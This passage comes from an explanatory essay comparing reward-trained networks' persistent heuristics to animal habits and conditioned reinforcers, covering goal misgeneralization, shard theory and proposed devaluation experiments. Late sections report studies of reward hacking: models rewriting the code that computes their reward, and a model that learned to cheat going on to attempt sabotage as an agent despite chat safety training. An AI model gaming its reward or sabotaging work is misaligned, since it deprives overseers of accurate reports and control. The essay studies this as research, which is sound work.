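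Many developers leave the penalty out. The Olmo 3 developers say that removing it allows less restricted updates and didn't destabilise training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* sets it to zero because earlier work found that it can do harm when the reward is exact. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when reward was sparse. The paper's penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the answers, so it wouldn't pull a network back to its older behaviour.

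A network trained without a penalty for diverging from its reference model doesn't necessarily diverge far. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) found that, with the penalty switched off, the measured divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. That figure is an average, though, and could hide a large change in one behaviour.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each update, whether or not there is any reward, but at current settings it causes almost no forgetting. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay setting of 0.1. The optimizer multiplies the two, so each update removes one ten-millionth of a weight. Over 400 updates, the weights would lose about 0.004 percent of their size, and halving them would take nearly seven million updates. *Where Groups Split* uses a tenth of that decay setting,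 and *OpenThoughts-Agent* uses no decay for the policy.

Interference from other training is probably the most likely cause of change, and the hardest to calculate. The derivations assume that the algorithm can adjust each logit without changing the others. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this assumption and acknowledges that real logits depend on entangled internal parameters. An update that teaches a model to write better code may therefore raise or lower its preference for A in a situation unrelated to code.

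This matters most in systems like Olmo 3's, which discard silent groups. Once A and B both earn nothing, every group on that prompt is silent, and other prompts fill the batch. With no entropy bonus or reference penalty, and negligible weight decay, almost any change in the preference for A must then come from training on something else.

If the other tasks still reward the same heuristic, they could keep it strong after its original reward has gone. They could also gradually weaken it by rewarding something that conflicts with it, even if they never present the situation in which the network learned it. The direction and speed of the change depend on how much the tasks share inside the network, which can't be determined from the reward formula.

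## What trained networks have shown so far, and which comparison fits

No formula predicts how training on other tasks will affect a heuristic that no longer earns reward, so the evidence must come from experiments on trained networks. Few of these experiments copy the animal procedures, and most change the network's surroundings while leaving the reward the same. A network that behaves the same way in new surroundings may never have learned the difference between what it was doing and what earned the reward.

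### What people expect of an old heuristic

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, starts from the idea that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call each such influence on decisions a *shard*, and in their view human values consist of shards.

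The theory is about people, but its supporters expect much the same of networks that learn from reward. Reward shapes their heuristics, which need not aim at getting more of it. A very simple shard, such as a baby's tendency to reach for anything that looks like a lollipop, is close to Thorndike's bond between situation and response. Larger shards can draw on what a person knows about the world. Supporters use this to explain why most people avoid heroin despite knowing how rewarding it is, since the new value it created would override their present ones. A heuristic that draws on such knowledge could outlast its reward by steering behavior away from situations that would retrain it, which a lever-pressing habit or a liking for a click can't do.

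On another reading, networks come to value things that accompanied reward in training, much as a rat comes to value a click paired with food. If picking up a key regularly led to reward, the network heads for keys. It may take a new route to reach one, so the target stays the same even when the response changes.

Critics of shard theory expect old heuristics to matter less as systems improve. A commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans* thinks the theory is right about very basic reinforcement learning, but wonders whether larger systems that run for longer will develop higher-level goals. Others expect future algorithms to produce something close to pure reward maximisers. Such a capable planner would drop a heuristic as soon as it worked out that something else would bring more reward.

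That argument depends on the planner's goal. A moderately trained rat presses less after devaluation because the rat itself now dislikes the food. If a network plans well but its goal is to get keys, a change in the reward outside the network doesn't change that goal, and better planning just gets it more keys. Shard theorists similarly reply that an agent can choose by thinking through consequences without pursuing one fixed objective in every situation.

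### A bet about cheese and a prediction about potions

One dispute between the two sides concerned an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent found it about 69 percent of the time. A critic doubted that such results would hold for DreamerV3, an algorithm that also trains a model of the environment. The critic offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would find the cheese more than 90 percent of the time, and gave it about a one in five chance of exceeding 99 percent. One of the maze researchers would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 percent and very surprised by one above 99.

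Their views were closer than this suggests. Both expected DreamerV3 to learn the training mazes faster, and the researcher accepted that an algorithm that planned ahead at the moment of acting would be a different case. A low score also wouldn't show that a heuristic had outlived its reward, because going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned almost the same in training, which did little to teach the agent the difference. Other agents from the same researchers are more informative here. They trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area, in mazes no larger than 25 by 25, and still sometimes went to the corner even though doing so had often been a mistake in training.

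Peli Grietzer proposed an experiment to test whether an agent keeps following an established heuristic when a reward conflicts with it. The agent plays a game that rewards high jumps. Once the agent can jump well, the game adds items that raise or lower how high it can jump, and training continues until the agent has learned about them. The game then adds green potions, which weaken the agent's jumping but multiply its reward by more than enough to make up for the loss.

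Grietzer tentatively predicts that the agent will try green potions, receive the extra reward and then avoid them, because it already tends to avoid anything that weakens its jumping. He allows that the outcome could depend on whether the reward strengthens potion-drinking faster than the agent learns what potions do to its jumping.

The idea helps in choosing between the animal comparisons. An agent that values height has a reason to avoid a potion it has never met before, while a habit of jumping gives it none. Avoidance alone wouldn't be convincing, though, because an agent that drinks green potions on 1 percent of occasions will learn about their reward slowly, by the *p*(1 − *p*) rule, whatever made it drink so few. A better version would add a blue potion with the same net gain in reward and no effect on jumping. If the agent took up the blue potion quickly but left the green one alone,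 the green potion's effect on jumping would be the likely reason.

### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes the best-known case of a network apparently valuing a proxy. An agent moved through mazes with keys and locked chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

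In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them couldn't open anything. The game displayed pictures of the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game chasing these pictures while chests stayed locked. This is a little like the sign-tracking rats that bite the lever.

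A fixed response can't explain this, because the agent was finding its way to keys through new mazes. It behaved as if keys were worth having. But chests still gave the same reward as in training, and the agent had no experience of mazes where collecting another key was useless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and explains why ordinary training does not remove the preference for keys. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up slightly too early but still opens chests, so it does almost as well as an agent that values only chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys.

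If each of the seven surplus keys takes ten steps to collect, and reward loses 1 percent of its value with each step of delay, then collecting them all before opening any chest multiplies the value of the chests by 0.99^70, or about 0.49. The preference for keys would therefore reduce the reward by about half in mazes with many keys, but barely reduce it in mazes with few.

More varied training can prevent this sort of preference. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples and could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. In 200-step games, agents trained only on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

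The 25-step agents had never learned when shields stop being useful, which makes them poor evidence for a lasting habit or a lasting proxy. The comparison is also between agents trained differently from the start, so it doesn't show how fast an agent that already overvalues shields would lose the preference in longer games.

### Games that became easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on Atari games for 200 million frames and tested them on altered versions, most of them simpler. In Freeway, where the player gets a chicken across a busy road, the cars stood still. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stayed still while the ball travelled towards the agent.

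About 130 people played 15 games and then altered versions of them. They did better on the altered versions of 13 games, slightly worse on one and noticeably worse on another. The trained agents mostly did much worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, whose performance fell least among the standard deep-learning algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. When the paddle stops moving, the agent plays badly even though the game has become easier.

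The agent kept responding to the paddle after the paddle stopped being informative, which looks like a habit, but the reward for winning points had not changed. The paddle and the ball had moved together in training, so training did little to teach the agent which of them mattered. The comparison with people also somewhat favors the people, who had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents got no further training. Measuring durability would require continuing to train the agents on the altered game and seeing how long the old response lasted.

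The result also depends on how the agent represents the game. Agents that first identified the objects on the screen and then chose actions with decision trees lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. A shortcut may reflect what a network had available to learn from more than how firmly reward fixed it.

### Overtraining an agent with a habit system

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, came much closer to the animal procedures. Their agent has two networks. The *control policy* learns from reward and chooses the actions. The *default policy* learns to imitate the control policy, and noise in its connections keeps it simple. Training penalizes the control policy for departing from the default. The design resembles Miller's earlier repetition model, but the default policy copies action probabilities instead of the actions themselves.

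In the first phase, pressing a lever earned a reward of 1 half the time, and doing something else always earned 0.1. The researchers varied the length of this phase from 100 to 2,000 trials. The lever then earned nothing for 750 trials. In one version the alternative now earned 0.6 on average, and in the other it still earned 0.1. The agents kept learning throughout.

The agents kept pressing after pressing stopped earning reward, and the longer the first phase had lasted, the more they were still pressing at the end. Removing the default policy weakened this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps rats flexible. The test used a form of omission rather than devaluation. This makes the result stronger in one way, because a conditioned reinforcer such as a click would have lost its value under the same treatment.

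The penalty explains much of the persistence. Suppose the default policy presses 99 percent of the time, which is a logit difference of 4.6, and stays fixed. With the penalty coefficient of 0.1 that Moskovitz and colleagues used, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

*L* = 4.6 − (reward for the alternative − reward for the lever) / 0.1

When the alternative earns 0.6, *L* is −1.4 and the agent presses on about 20 percent of trials. When the alternative earns 0.1, *L* is 3.6 and the agent presses on about 97 percent of trials, even though pressing earns nothing. In the real simulations, the default policy gradually shifts toward the new behaviour, so pressing should decline in both cases, but more slowly when the alternative is only slightly better than pressing.

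The persistence comes largely from something like a habit system that the researchers built into the agent, so this result doesn't show that networks in general behave the same way. Many developers train language models with no penalty for leaving an earlier policy.

### Language models after further training

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether reward makes a language model hold on to what it already expects. The researchers trained small models from scratch on games in which, for example, a key opens a chest. The games had been played by an ideal player that revised its expectations correctly after every failure, so the researchers could set exactly how strongly the models expected the key to work.

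Before reward training, the models switched to something else after a failure about as often as the ideal player did. The researchers then rewarded successful games and measured the change. They describe the trained agents as "decisive, not stubborn".

This counts against the idea that reward only makes a model's existing behavior more fixed. The expectation about keys came from imitation, so the result doesn't test an old reward's influence. The limit in the title matters more for persistence. A model can learn to switch only if it sometimes switches during training and succeeds.

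Some repetition in language models comes from text in their context rather than from a trained habit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that use software tools and repeat a call they have just seen fail. Across 24 tasks, telling the models not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition. Blocking the exact call worked better, and the models then wrote different calls instead of rewording the same one. Showing a model the text of the failed call again made it more likely to repeat that call.

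The cause there is text in the current conversation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend checking for this by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over, because a tendency that persists must be in the weights.

A review covered 43 studies that gave machines psychiatric labels or produced comparable states in them. Only two involved a language model whose state came purely from the consequences of its own actions. One of these was the review's own experiment, in which pairs of identical small models performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If control over reward made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 65,000. Evidently, reward history can change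 a model in a lasting way, and the change is neither a response nor a valued proxy.

The other is Denison and colleagues' study of reward hacking. They trained models on a series of tasks in which the models could earn reward without doing the work. Although nobody had trained them to, the models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. Retraining models not to cheat on the earlier tasks made this tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

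In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Safety training on more varied prompts was more effective.

This result resembles Bouton's rats, which stopped pressing in one chamber and started again in another. It also fits the policy-gradient formula, since the extra training covered chat but not work as an agent. It doesn't look much like a lever habit, because the behavior that persisted was much broader than the cheating that had earned reward. It is also unclear whether the model valued some proxy. The model may have learned from text that programmers who cheat tend to do other bad things, in which case the reward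 strengthened a whole character. Schulz and Scheuber discuss this possibility under the name *persona*.

None of these experiments varied the length of the original training and then measured how long the behaviour lasted. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes to do this. A language model would first learn from human feedback to follow a rule of conduct while doing a task, then train with reward only for completing the task. The experimenters would vary the length of each phase. They would also reverse the order and measure how much human feedback it takes to undo what the model learned from task reward.

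The proposal includes a version with a penalty for moving away from the model that human feedback produced. As the lever calculation suggests, this penalty could make the behavior persist strongly even if the training itself had left only a weak habit, so the version without the penalty is a better test of the habit.

### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber describe a closer copy of the rat experiment. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from overly strong habits or from weak goal-directed control. In their design, an agent earns particular outcomes by giving particular responses to cues. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time.

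The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either unannounced, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Next they test whether the agent still responds for it, without feedback so that the agent can't learn from the test. They also test whether the agent has learned which response earns which outcome. Finally, they silence the network's direct pathway from cue to response and check whether the agent becomes sensitive to the devaluation.

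| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of the outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits are too strong | Only the copy with long training keeps responding | Intact | The agent stops responding for the devalued outcome |
| Goal-directed control is weak | Both copies keep responding | Impaired | The agent still responds for it |

This would distinguish a strong habit from a poor memory of the outcome, which the standard rat test can't do. Silencing the pathway corresponds to inactivating the infralimbic cortex in overtrained rats, and experimenters could silence it in one copy of an agent while keeping another as an exact control.

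Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about habits, so it might keep responding after long training because textbooks describe that result. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is to ask models from other developers to predict the result. If they predict it correctly from a description, a match with the theory proves little. The second is a *told copy*, an untrained version of the agent that is given an account of the training. The silencing test avoids the problem because the experimenters change the network and leave its input alone.

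Nobody appears to have published the experiment yet. Anyone who runs it will need to make sure the devaluation works. Under GRPO, setting an outcome's reward to zero might teach the agent nothing, because groups with equal rewards don't affect training. The agent would then keep responding and appear habitual, as would a rat that still liked its pellets after a failed devaluation. The experimenters could check by offering the agent a direct choice between the devalued outcome and another one, with the trained responses unavailable.

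The silencing test also needs an agent whose habits and goal-directed control are in separable parts. Moskovitz's agent meets that condition because the researchers designed it with two parts. In a navigation task with one common destination and one rare one, the intact agent went wherever the cue directed it. Without its control policy, it ignored the cue and always headed for the common destination. But a language model may have no pathway that carries only habits, and Schulz and Scheuber accept that the silencing test would then be impossible.

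Their design has no test for conditioned reinforcement, so even a clear result wouldn't settle whether a heuristic is more like a habit or more like a liking for a conditioned reinforcer. It could help to add a condition in which a particular symbol accompanies the outcome throughout training. Afterwards, a new response would produce only the symbol, and the experimenters would continue training with no other reward. An agent that had only a habit would have no reason to take up the new response. If an agent did take it up, the symbol would have become a reinforcer, and the experimenters could count how many presentations of the symbol it took for the effect to fade.

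### Weighing the habit against the click

Habits are the better comparison for how long most networks' preferences last, even though overtrained rats aren't reliably insensitive to devaluation. A network with fixed weights can't unlearn a preference for keys the way a rat unlearns its liking for a click. Even if training continues without reward, a policy trained by policy gradients changes little. Conditioned reinforcers are the better comparison only for systems that choose actions by stored values.

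The experiments support this less strongly than the mathematics does. Moskovitz's lever-pressing experiment is the only clear case where longer training made a response last longer without reward, and its agent had a purpose-built default policy. The shield collectors, the key collectors and the Pong players mostly show how networks behave when training never taught them a distinction. These failures matter in practice, but they would occur even if every heuristic were easy to unlearn.

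The click looks like the closer comparison for how training carries over to new behaviour. A rat's habit of pressing one lever doesn't make it pull a chain, whereas the key collector found its way to keys in unfamiliar mazes, and Denison's models went from easy forms of cheating to rewriting reward code.

However, the click trains the rat to make a new response, and keys have not yet done this for the agent. The key collector learned nothing in its test mazes and only used its existing skill of getting to keys. To show that keys work like a click, someone would have to continue training with keys available but no chests, and find that keys alone strengthened an action the agent had never learned. In an actor-critic system this could happen until the critic's estimate faded, but under GRPO it shouldn't happen at all.

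The comparisons differ most on whether a heuristic could grow into a general drive, such as gathering resources in every setting. If heuristics are like habits, this should be rare, because each habit is tied to the situation that built it and training would have to build the same tendency separately in each situation. A general drive is easier to imagine if heuristics work like conditioned reinforcers, such as a click that an animal has learned to like. Money has value for people partly because it has led to many different rewards, so losing interest in one of them hardly affects money's value. Similarly, a network trained on hundreds of different games where keys are useful could come to seek keys in a game where they do nothing.

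In a rat, such a drive would fade in every situation at once when food stopped following the click. A network's policy might not fade this way. The worrying case is therefore a tendency as broad as the rat's drive for the click but as persistent as a habit, a combination that neither animal finding describes.

So far there is little evidence for such breadth. The key collector's preference extended to new mazes in one game. The shield experiment suggests that varied training can work against a general drive, because the network encounters situations where the proxy doesn't lead to reward and can learn to distinguish them. But the training has to include enough of those situations. If gathering resources led to reward in nearly every task, more variety would make the drive broader, and the few tasks where it did harm might be too rare to correct it.
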